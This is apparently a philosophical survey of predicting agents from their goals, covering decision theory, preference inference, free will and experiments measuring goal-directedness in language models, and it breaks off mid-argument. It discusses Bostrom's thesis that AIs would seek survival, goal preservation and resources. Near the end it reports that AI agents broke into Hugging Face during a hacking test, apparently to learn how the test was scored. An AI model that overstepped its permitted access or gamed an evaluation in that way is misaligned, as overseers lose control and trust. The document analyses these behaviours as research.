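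Even two agents who accept evidential decision theory can behave differently. Suppose the predictors will reveal their prediction before Sia chooses, unless Sia first pays them 90 paperclips to keep quiet. Once Sia knows the prediction, it will have no reason to hand back a paperclip. A "sophisticated" agent foresees this, pays the 90 to stay ignorant, hands one back and ends up with 9. A "resolute" agent adopts the best plan at the start and keeps to it, so it pays nothing, hands one back even after learning the prediction and ends up with 99. The two agents want the same thing and have the same information about the game, so to predict their choices we also need to know how they plan.

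### Predicting the result but not the moves

Knowing that a player is skilled can help a forecaster predict the result of a game without helping to predict the moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He believed that Garry Kasparov was a better chess player than "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster, so he expected Kasparov to win. But to guess either man's next move, he could only look for the best move himself, so he would have made the same guess for both.

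If Yudkowsky could always find Kasparov's move by looking for the best one, he would be as good at chess as Kasparov. We can predict that White will capture the rook to avoid immediate checkmate because we can see that no other move prevents it. But when an agent is much better than we are at pursuing its goal, we cannot work out most of its choices from the goal, although we can be more confident that it will succeed.

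In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport in a city that is unfamiliar to him but where the friend lives. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, and would be just as confident if they had started from another part of the city. He noted that besides knowing that the friend wants him to catch his flight, he has to know that the friend is familiar with the city and can plan well enough to get him there.

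Yudkowsky thought it remarkable that anyone could predict the outcome of a process without being able to predict its steps. Some of his readers disagreed. One pointed out that a pinball bounces unpredictably and still falls into the hole at the bottom. Another, commenting on a 2012 rerun of his post, made the same point about coin tosses, which, like decaying atoms, are predictable in large numbers.

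The pinball and the coin aren't pursuing anything, and neither is a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. We can usually tell such things from agents by interfering and seeing whether they adjust to reach the same outcome. If we put a barrier around the hole, the ball stops at the barrier, and if we weight the coin, it lands heads more often. If we close a road, the driver takes another one. The driver may even head away from the airport to reach a motorway. Gravity, by contrast, does not make water flow uphill a little in order to flow down a lot later, as one reader observed.

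The thermostat is a harder case because it does compensate. Another reader used it to argue that Yudkowsky's examples were unremarkable. If we set a thermostat to 20 degrees, we can predict the room's temperature for as long as we like, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader thought the driver and Kasparov work the same way, since each does whatever the circumstances require to reach the goal. This seems to explain why such forecasts succeed, but it also implies that they can succeed for systems nobody would call free or responsible.

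### Readings that fit everything an agent does

Yudkowsky knew what Kasparov wanted because the rules of chess define winning. Usually a forecaster has to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour cannot identify the goal without some assumption about how rational the agent is.

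"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides an agent into two parts. A reward function, *R*, gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, turns this function into a policy, which specifies what the agent will do in every situation. The observer sees only the policy, *p*(*R*), and has to work out both parts from it. But any reward function will produce the observed policy if paired with a suitable planner.

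For example, define −*p* as the planner that treats every reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*).

If *p* always chooses the best action according to *R*, then −*p* always chooses the worst action according to −*R*, which is the same action. The honest doctor could value true records and do whatever best protects them, or value false records and always do whatever serves that aim worst. Both readings predict that she will refuse the administrator, and their predictions are the same in every other situation. Watching her for longer wouldn't help an observer choose between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

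When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a reading by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. We can turn a program for the first reading of the doctor into one for the second by adding instructions to reverse two signs, so the two programs are about equally long.

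The simplest readings of the doctor's behaviour are ones that nobody would accept. On one, she values nothing and would behave the same way whatever she valued. On another, all she values in any situation is doing exactly what she does. Each is little longer than a description of her behaviour. No reading that fits her behaviour can be much shorter than that description, because we can calculate the behaviour from the reading.

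A sensible reading of a human is probably much longer, since it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify the strength of this effect for each kind of good. Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove that sensible readings are longer, and they admitted that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct reading of the doctor was the shortest program. Their result applies to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few instructions.

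People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

Davidson holds that people's desires must broadly fit their conduct. This principle rules out a doctor who wants false records and always acts against that desire, but it allows many other interpretations. In Stich's example, a man at the checkout eats chocolate although it gives him hives. He may care more about the taste than about his skin, or he may care more about his skin and have given in to temptation. The principle allows both interpretations because each makes him broadly rational.

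Knowing an agent's goal helps forecasters because they have seen the agent act in only some situations and have to extrapolate to others. If a shop moves its chocolate to a back shelf, a man who bought it because he gave in to temptation will probably leave without any, while a man who bought it because he loves the taste will go and find it. Forecasters would not need the goal if they already knew what the agent would do in every situation. The goal also matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem which implies that a helper who knows only how someone behaves cannot rule out doing at least half as much damage, by that person's own standards, as the worst possible helper.

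### A known goal and an unknown world model

Suppose that the forecaster does know the goal and that the agent is perfectly rational. She may still not know the agent's world model, its internal representation of how its actions affect the world. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far this limits prediction. They are researchers at Google DeepMind, and they start from four assumptions:

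1. The agent behaves as if it has a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others and on hidden factors.
2. It always chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
3. The observer can see how much utility each action produces.
4. The agent is "grounded" in the environment where the observer has watched it, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for the observable effects of each action there.

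The observer knows these probabilities too, so in the familiar environment she can work out the best action and predict that the agent will take it. Bellot and colleagues call the agent *weakly predictable* after something changes if there is at least one action it would not take under any world model compatible with the observer's observations. They call it *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all actions but one in this way.

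In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and aims to produce as many good outcomes as possible. Blood pressure also affects the outcome and is recorded as either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can tell which type a patient belongs to. In the table, 1 means a good outcome and 0 a bad one, and each pair gives the outcome of treatment 0, then that of treatment 1.

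| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Outcomes at usual blood pressure (both models) | Blood pressure fixed at 1: first model | Blood pressure fixed at 1: second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.4, 0.6** | **0.2, 0.8** | **0.8, 0.4** |

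Among ordinary patients, treatment 1 works for three of the five patient types and treatment 0 works for two, so the system prefers treatment 1. Now it has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Types 1 and 4 had that blood pressure anyway, so the two models agree about them. But nobody has seen types 2, 3 and 5 with a blood pressure of 1, and the models disagree about them.

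Under the first model, treatments 0 and 1 now have expected values of 0.2 and 0.8, so the system should keep preferring treatment 1. Under the second, the values are 0.8 and 0.4, so it should switch to treatment 0. An observer could know the system's goal exactly, and have complete statistics on how both treatments affect ordinary patients, and still be unable to predict which treatment it would choose.

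Their first theorem states when an observer can rule out an option after an intervention of this kind. She compares two options. When the variable already had its new value, she can see how well each option does. For all other cases, she assumes the worst about the first option and the best about the second. If the first still does better, the agent will not choose the second. If no pair of options passes this test, she cannot rule out any option.

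In the example, two fifths of patients had a blood pressure of 1 anyway. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, which guarantees it an expected value of at least 0.4. Treatment 0 worked for half of them, and it might work for everyone else, so its expected value could be as high as 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The worst-case advantage of treatment 1 is therefore

0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

The same calculation gives treatment 0 a worst-case advantage of −0.8. Since neither figure is positive, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

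She could do better if more of the patients she had seen had a blood pressure of 1. Let *q* be their share, and suppose the two treatments work as well for them as before. The worst-case advantage of treatment 1 is then

*q* − (*q*/2 + 1 − *q*) = 1.5*q* − 1,

which is positive when *q* is more than two thirds. She could then predict that the system would choose treatment 1, and she would not have learned anything more about its goal. She would only have seen more cases that resembled the new one.

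### What if the agent is less than ideal?

Real agents may not meet these assumptions. Bellot and colleagues relaxed several of them and recalculated treatment 1's worst-case advantage over treatment 0. If the system's beliefs about the familiar environment may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, the worst-case advantage falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the system chooses the better option only when it is better by some minimum amount, the observer has to show that the worst-case advantage exceeds that amount, not just zero.

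The system may also have learned a slightly different goal from the one its designers measure. Suppose they record a biological marker of health, but the system pursues a different definition of health, one that includes at least 90 per cent of the patients whom the marker classes as healthy. The worst-case advantage of treatment 1 is then −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's goal relates to the marker, the worst-case advantage is −1, the lowest possible value, and she learns nothing from her observations.

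The observer can narrow the range if she has watched the agent in several environments, especially ones where someone had already changed some of the relevant variables, or if she knows something about which variables affect which. But if the agent knows only that something about patients' blood pressure will change, and not how, she cannot rule out any of its options, however much behaviour she has seen.

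Some beliefs remain hidden even if nothing changes. Under a common definition of fairness, a decision about someone is fair if it would have turned out equally well had she belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. Bellot and colleagues proved that an observer can never tell from an agent's behaviour whether it believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

These theorems concern what an observer can guarantee, but if she has reason to think the first world model is much more likely than the second, she can still sensibly bet on treatment 1. Experiments are needed to find out whether such bets succeed for actual AI systems. She might also examine the system's program to learn which model it has, but that would be prediction from mechanism. The honest doctor's colleague can find out more easily, by asking her what she expects to happen when the hospital adopts a new record-keeping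 system.

### Aims that serve almost any goal

A forecaster can sometimes predict an agent's action without knowing its goal. White will capture the rook whether she wants to win, to draw or only to keep the game going. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an agent could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so an extremely intelligent machine might want only to calculate the digits of π. But he also argued, in his thesis of instrumental convergence, that we could predict some of such a machine's behaviour, because survival, keeping its present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources are useful for almost any goal.

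Bostrom argued that a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of π could calculate more of them with more computers, and that people would be both a possible threat to its work and a source of raw material. He suggested that catastrophe might be the default outcome of creating such a machine.

Gallow replies that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because trying would take most of their time and they would probably fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources or improving its own intelligence would make you wait longer.

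Gallow then tests the thesis by supposing that we know nothing about what Sia wants. He treats the value Sia places on each possible outcome as a random draw. Every outcome has the same average value, values above and below the average are equally likely, and knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help us predict the value of another. So for any two options in a single decision, such as acquiring resources or not, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other.

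With three or more options, the odds need not be equal. If we also assume that the values follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average of the values of its possible results, so it tends to be middling. A certain outcome is therefore more likely than a gamble to be either the best option or the worst. Suppose Sia can have one outcome for certain or take either of two even gambles, each between two other outcomes. It will choose the certain outcome about 37 per cent of the time and each gamble about 32 per cent.

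Gallow also finds some support for one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's present goals. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it will choose the first prize. If it keeps them, it will get whichever prize it prefers. There are three possible outcomes, and Sia keeps its desires in two of them. If the values of all three are random draws from the same distribution, there is a two in three chance that the best outcome is one where Sia keeps its desires, so Sia has a two in three chance of keeping them.

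For much the same reason, Sia tends to prefer options that lead to more choices later. If it is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends as soon as it takes one, there is a 90 per cent chance that it most wants a later prize and passes up the first. But Gallow points out that preferring more choices can also put Sia's survival at risk. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. With random desires, it will probably play, because most of its available plans begin that way.

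A forecaster who knows nothing about Sia's desires has little basis for predicting most of Sia's individual decisions. Gallow proves that in a choice among three options, Sia has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each one, so no option can have more than a 50 per cent chance.

Bostrom's defenders can object that Gallow's random draws treat a world with a million paperclips and a world with a million and one as unrelated, so that Sia might love the first and hate the second. An agent that wants paperclips will usually prefer worlds with more of them, and resources help to make more. But this objection assumes that more resources would serve Sia's goal, and they would not help with some orderly goals, such as delivering some milk quickly. Whether we should expect an unknown agent to gather resources seems to depend on how likely its goal is to be open-ended, like making paperclips.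 Gallow says that we need evidence about what AI systems will want.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further than Gallow and denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals at all. Someone who gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal she has, because the goal is no longer hers. That seems right if a woman just stops caring whether she drinks, but it is less convincing if she has to decide today whether to take a pill that will make her stop caring tomorrow. When she decides, she still wants to stay sober, and taking the pill would make her less likely to do so.

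Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and that neither of the two kinds of account Sharadin considers supports the dangerous version of the thesis. One kind defines promotion in terms of probability, but it is hard for any such account to say what we should compare the action with. Building a second computer may make Sia more likely to reach the trillionth digit of π than doing nothing would, but less likely than continuing to calculate on the first.

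To make the right comparison, a forecaster needs to know what else the agent could do. When the agent has few options, a prediction can be safe even if the forecaster doesn't know the goal. We can predict that a passenger who has just checked in at an airport will go through security, even if we don't know where she is flying or why, because there is no other way to reach the planes.

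## When does a machine's goal predict its behaviour better than its program does?

Nobody can yet predict a whole person from mechanism, but a machine's owner often has its complete program. She can run a copy, give it the same inputs and watch what it does. If the program makes some choices at random, she can run it many times and learn how likely each one is. A forecast from the machine's goal is worth having only if it offers something more, such as taking less work or covering situations that nobody has tried.

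List, who thinks Luther could have recanted, uses the success of such goal-based accounts to decide whether a machine has free will.

### Three conditions for free will

On List's theory, anything with free will meets three conditions:

1. *Intentional agency*: it pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities*: it has more than one course of action open to it.
3. *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

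A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three conditions, and a sleepwalker does not. List applies the same conditions to machines. He does not think a machine's mindless parts prevent it from meeting them, since people also consist of mindless cells.

List argues that a computer running a deterministic program can meet the second condition, even though each of its states allows only one next state, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose a delivery robot has four detailed states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and its program always takes *a* to *c* and *b* to *d*. In everyday terms, *a* and *b* are both "waiting at the junction with a parcel for the hospital", *c* is "turning left" and *d* is "turning right". If we know the robot is in *a*, we can rule out a right turn. But the everyday description allows either turn, so the robot is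 deterministic at the detailed level but not at the everyday one.

Campbell asked whether a person could have chosen differently with everything exactly as it was. List can answer that, when we explain choices, "everything" covers the person's situation and state of mind but not the state of every cell. Campbell would probably object that a robot in state *a* was never going to turn right. Nobody thinks a tossed coin chooses how it lands, yet it also has two possible results if we leave out enough detail.

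List therefore needs a further argument, which he bases on how we explain what agents do. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter has several parties to choose from, compares them by her preferences, and picks one. The explanation would fail without the options, so List infers that if this kind of explanation is the best one for a system's behaviour, we have good reason to think the system has options. But the explanation may require only that the system compares the options, not that it could take any of them. A route planner may compare hundreds of routes and still display the same one every time for the same map and traffic.

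Predictable agents make this problem harder. List holds that an agent can be free and predictable if it chooses for reasons that other people understand, as he does when he avoids alcohol. But if his state of mind includes a dislike of alcohol and always leads him to order something else, even the everyday description seems to leave only one possibility. He could say that a dislike affects what he will choose without limiting what he can choose, which is close to his view of Luther. The argument about levels would then contribute little to his case that the agent is free.

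The third condition, which uses List and Menzies's difference-making account of causes, is easier to test. If we give a route planner a new destination, it finds a new route, whatever phone it runs on.

### Could a machine lose its free will because we understood it?

Almost anything can be described as pursuing a goal, so List says we should credit a system with choice only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. He thinks this excludes thermostats, because a mechanical account of a thermostat is at least as simple as one that mentions beliefs and desires.

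*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, considers a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder still. Someone could predict this from the wiring, but not from the thermostat's supposed goal of a warm room. Unlike the thermostat, a person who wanted to be warm would notice the problem and switch the air conditioner off. Levine connects this with a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that are told of such changes and still do nearly as well as possible. The behaviour of these agents must contain enough information to reconstruct an accurate causal model of their surroundings.

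List also excludes simple chess programs, because we can describe one as a rule that takes each position on the board to the next, without mentioning choice. But a complete table of positions and replies would be far too long to write out, so in practice we would state the rule by saying that the program picks the move with the highest score. He concedes in a note that such a rule may still involve choice.

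He allows that some AI systems may pass, if they are so complex that explaining them without goals is "practically infeasible". This seems to make free will depend on how much engineers can explain. Suppose they can explain a household robot today only by its goals, but in ten years they can explain everything it does from its program. The robot has not changed, so it would be odd if it had lost its free will. Nozick raised the same difficulty for Dennett's account of belief with his example of the Martians.

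List can answer this because he treats a successful explanation as evidence that an agent has a capacity, not as what gives the agent that capacity. His driving licence is evidence that he can drive, but he would still know how to drive if he lost the licence. Similarly, the engineers might lose some of their evidence that the robot has free will even though the robot's capacities haven't changed.

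But it is unclear why the engineers' difficulty was ever evidence. A badly written program that only adds up invoices can be impossible to follow. A better reason for preferring the goal would be that it covers cases that a trace of the program leaves out, as Dennett argued about the stockbroker's order. This would hold however well the engineers understood the program. It also holds for chess programs, however, since two programs with entirely different code will both capture the rook to avoid checkmate. List therefore seems to have to either grant that chess programs have free will or let free will depend on what people find feasible. He thinks that free will comes in degrees, so he could perhaps say that chess programs have very little.

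Understanding a program might also strengthen the case for free will. The engineers might make sense of the robot by finding internal states that represent its surroundings and its aims. List notes that people who want explainable AI systems have a reason to build them with such states.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison between explanations into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how it responds to each input, and an "agent" by what it is trying to achieve. An observer starts out thinking that a system is equally likely to be either. She then watches what it does and applies Bayes' rule:

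P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Here *A* is the probability of that behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. *D* is its probability if the system is a device, averaged over the ways the device might respond to its inputs.

A falling stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "switch on the heating if the temperature is too low" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the target". Orseau and colleagues consider part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo to be clearly an agent. This part is a neural network that can play well by reacting only to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would mostly be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

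They tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle were an agent, its goal would be one of the balloons, and it would usually take a shortest route there. If it were a device, it would respond only to its last move and what was in the next square. With 4 possible last moves and 6 kinds of square, there are 24 situations, and so 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible devices. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they report.

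| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient walk to the blue balloon is strong evidence of a goal because the balloon was hard to reach, and a device would have been unlikely to get there. Neither explanation predicts the random moves well, and the observer chooses the device only because there is no third option.

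Her conclusion also depends on what kinds of agents she considers. In another test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to the green one. The device explanation of these moves is about a trillion times better if she assumes that agents never change their goals, but the agent explanation of the same moves is about 700 trillion times better if she allows an occasional change.

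An observer with unlimited computing power could redescribe any agent as a device by adding a planning program to the description of its goal. Because that program has a fixed length, the agent explanation's advantage could never exceed a fixed amount, however long she watched. The advantage can last only if she also counts the computation needed to make a prediction. Orseau and colleagues noticed that this could favour the agent explanation too much, since their method lets it use the results of planning without counting the computation behind them. Almost anything might then look like an agent, so they suggested giving the agent explanation a handicap.

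### Measuring how well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) asked how much better we can predict a system by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their main example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

The predictor assumes that the mouse wants cheese but not that it is good at getting it. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, she predicts

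P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how reliably the mouse acts on its goal. When β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it approaches perfection. She chooses whichever β gives the best predictions. Here that is ln 2, about 0.69, which makes the probability exactly 0.8. The mouse's score is the average logarithm of the probability she gave to its actual moves, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

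0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores about 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as the first, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score instead.

They also applied the measure to agents crossing a grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. They made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to as many as four. This lowered the scores of agents that pursued it perfectly, because many routes now counted as success and the goal was less useful for predicting which one an agent would take. But the scores stayed high when a program searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal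 that included only those squares fitted their behaviour better than the real one. A forecaster who relied on that narrower goal could mispredict the agents if somebody blocked the nearest squares.

The measure depends heavily on what the goal is about. If goals can be about a system's own actions, every system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score, because we can say that it wants to do exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces. A system's score may be misleadingly low if it has a goal that nobody thought to include.

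A high score also does not show that the goal predicts better than the mechanism does, since the measure compares the goal only with random guessing. A thermostat that always turns on the heating when the room is too cold gets the maximum score, and so would a mouse that turned towards the smell of cheese by reflex. List's test requires comparing the goal with the best explanation that does not mention goals. Of these two methods, only the comparison between agents and devices does this.

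### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that we cannot objectively measure a system's goals from either its behaviour or its internal workings.

Some of their objections to behavioural measures concern goals that are out of reach. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse that searches hard for it gets no more than one that wanders at random. Both therefore score 0 on the measure MacDermott and colleagues proposed, though the first may be desperate for cheese. The same problem arises when someone spends an hour searching the house for keys she left at work. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this, since they say a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, not necessarily the lack of a goal.

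It is harder to say exactly what the goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat, and may want it now or later. These goals all predict the same behaviour in the original maze. Experimenters could distinguish some of them by swapping the cheese for bread, but other possibilities would always remain.

Agents are also harder to predict from their goals when they respond to one another. Suppose two mice are competing for the cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, the first has to work out what the second thinks the first will do, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become unmanageable. Forecasters face the same problem with people, and usually cope by following only the first few steps of the reasoning.

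Looking inside the system has its own problems. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal states, so what we learn from one may not apply to the other. Part of what makes something the goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might have learned to look for something yellow, which in its maze is always cheese, without having any internal representation of cheese as such.

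Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers, or weights, which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, but they admit that the program may have been unsuited to the job. Sorting data into two classes is also a very minimal goal, and comparing the weights of many networks is harder than studying how one network responds to its inputs.

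They conclude that scores for goal-directedness measure how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system by itself. The scores need not be arbitrary, since everyone who describes the mouse's options and the cheese in the same way will calculate 0.19. Dennett would probably have been content with that, because he thought a pattern could be real even if people could reasonably describe it in different ways. The conclusion is a bigger problem for List, who wants a successful explanation to be evidence of a capacity that the system has regardless of who is observing it.

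### Do language models pursue the goals we give them?

Predicting a language model from its goals works only if those goals are fairly stable. Critics note that these models may give inconsistent answers when the user or the wording of the prompt changes. Some describe them as "stochastic parrots", which produce text that fits statistically with what came before. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply that accurate beliefs may help a system predict text, so whether a model has such beliefs is largely a question for experiments.

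Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal they have been given. They define goal-directedness as

(*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is how well the model does, *R*₀ is how well it would do by acting at random, and *R*\* is how well it would do if it used its relevant abilities fully. A weak model can therefore get the full score of 1 by doing its best.

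In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks it was given. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure the blocks any number of times, but every measurement had a random error, typically about 10 per cent. With four blocks, the average height is 15 centimetres for a random pair and 17 for the tallest pair. Suppose that a model measures well enough to average 16.8 centimetres but actually averages 15.9. It beats random choice by 0.9 centimetres when it could have beaten it by 1.8, so its score is one half.

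To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it separately on each part of the job, such as finding the height of a single block. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not use their abilities fully. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

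Someone who predicted these models' behaviour from the goal in the prompt and their known abilities would have expected better towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model fell well short of what it could have done.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and also when Everitt and colleagues measured how readily each model rebuilt a fallen tower. A forecaster who had seen a model give up easily on one task could therefore expect it to do so on another. This makes goal-directedness look more like a consistent trait than honesty did in Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren, but the models' tasks all involved stacking a few blocks, while the children faced much more varied temptations.

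The models may also have been pursuing other goals. Their developers may have trained them to give short answers and finish tasks promptly, which would discourage repeated measurements. If so, a forecaster who knew all their goals might have predicted their behaviour well. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the results of their own actions.

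### Looking inside a model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and internal representations of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a map of a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. If it pursued that goal perfectly, every move would lie on a shortest route. On grids 7 squares wide, 97 per cent of its moves did. On grids 15 squares wide, 79 per cent did, and in the most maze-like grids only 67 per cent did. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the map.

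Keys affected the model in ways that its goal did not predict. When the model needed a key to open a door on its way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data that keys help players make progress in games. A forecaster would need to know something about the model's training, as well as the goal in its prompt, to predict this behaviour.

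Arghal and colleagues then trained a second program, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurred, with about 70 per cent of the squares correct, but they showed roughly where the model and the goal were. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. These mistakes resemble that of the honest doctor who alters a correct record because someone has persuaded her that it is wrong.

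We should be cautious about the 58 per cent because the model had only four possible moves, so some of its mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the real grid was a better guide to the model's behaviour: about 87 per cent of its moves were right on that grid, compared with about 83 per cent on the reconstructed map. The reconstructed map did better only when Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, which also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

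Another probe predicted the model's moves from its internal activity. Just before the model made its first move, the probe could predict that move 66 per cent of the time. It could predict all of the first five moves at most 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Assuming that the model would take a shortest route seems to have worked better, but the two methods are not strictly comparable, because the probe had to predict the exact move, whereas the goal does not determine which of two equally good moves the model will make. Anyone who ran a copy of the model could also predict its moves better than the probe did.

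In this small world, the goal predicted the model's behaviour better than the researchers' partial reading of its mechanism did. This does not yet show that the model has causal control in List's sense, which requires its beliefs and goals to make a difference to what it does. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity at a single layer, in the places where their probes had read the map, its choice of moves did not change. It changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The probes may therefore have detected activity that predicts the model's moves but does not cause them.

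Outside the laboratory, people often look for an AI system's purpose only after it has done something unexpected. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The research organisation METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, a purpose it had not predicted. Levine notes that investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned about what to do. Researchers could test such an inference by giving similar agents the scoring program at the start of a sealed copy of the test and checking whether they still tried to break in.

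## Does it matter that someone else gave the agent its purpose?

The honest doctor's colleague would predict her refusals just as well if someone had secretly made her honest by tampering with her brain. But many philosophers think that whether she deserves credit for refusing depends partly on how she came to be honest.

The philosopher Alfred Mele separates these judgements with a story about two killers. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he deliberately got rid of his mixed feelings about torturing animals. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists erased her values overnight and gave her Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour George. She sees no good reason not to if she can get away with it, and she kills him that afternoon.

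Anyone who knew what the psychologists had done could have predicted Sally's actions from her new values as easily as they could predict Chuck's. Yet De Marco and Cyr write in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that many people judge Chuck responsible for the murder he committed but Sally not responsible for hers.

### Designed before birth

In another of Mele's examples, a goddess named Diana designs a whole person. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its complete state at one moment, and she wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She therefore assembles a zygote in a woman named Mary, having worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up and does what Diana planned. Mele's argument is:

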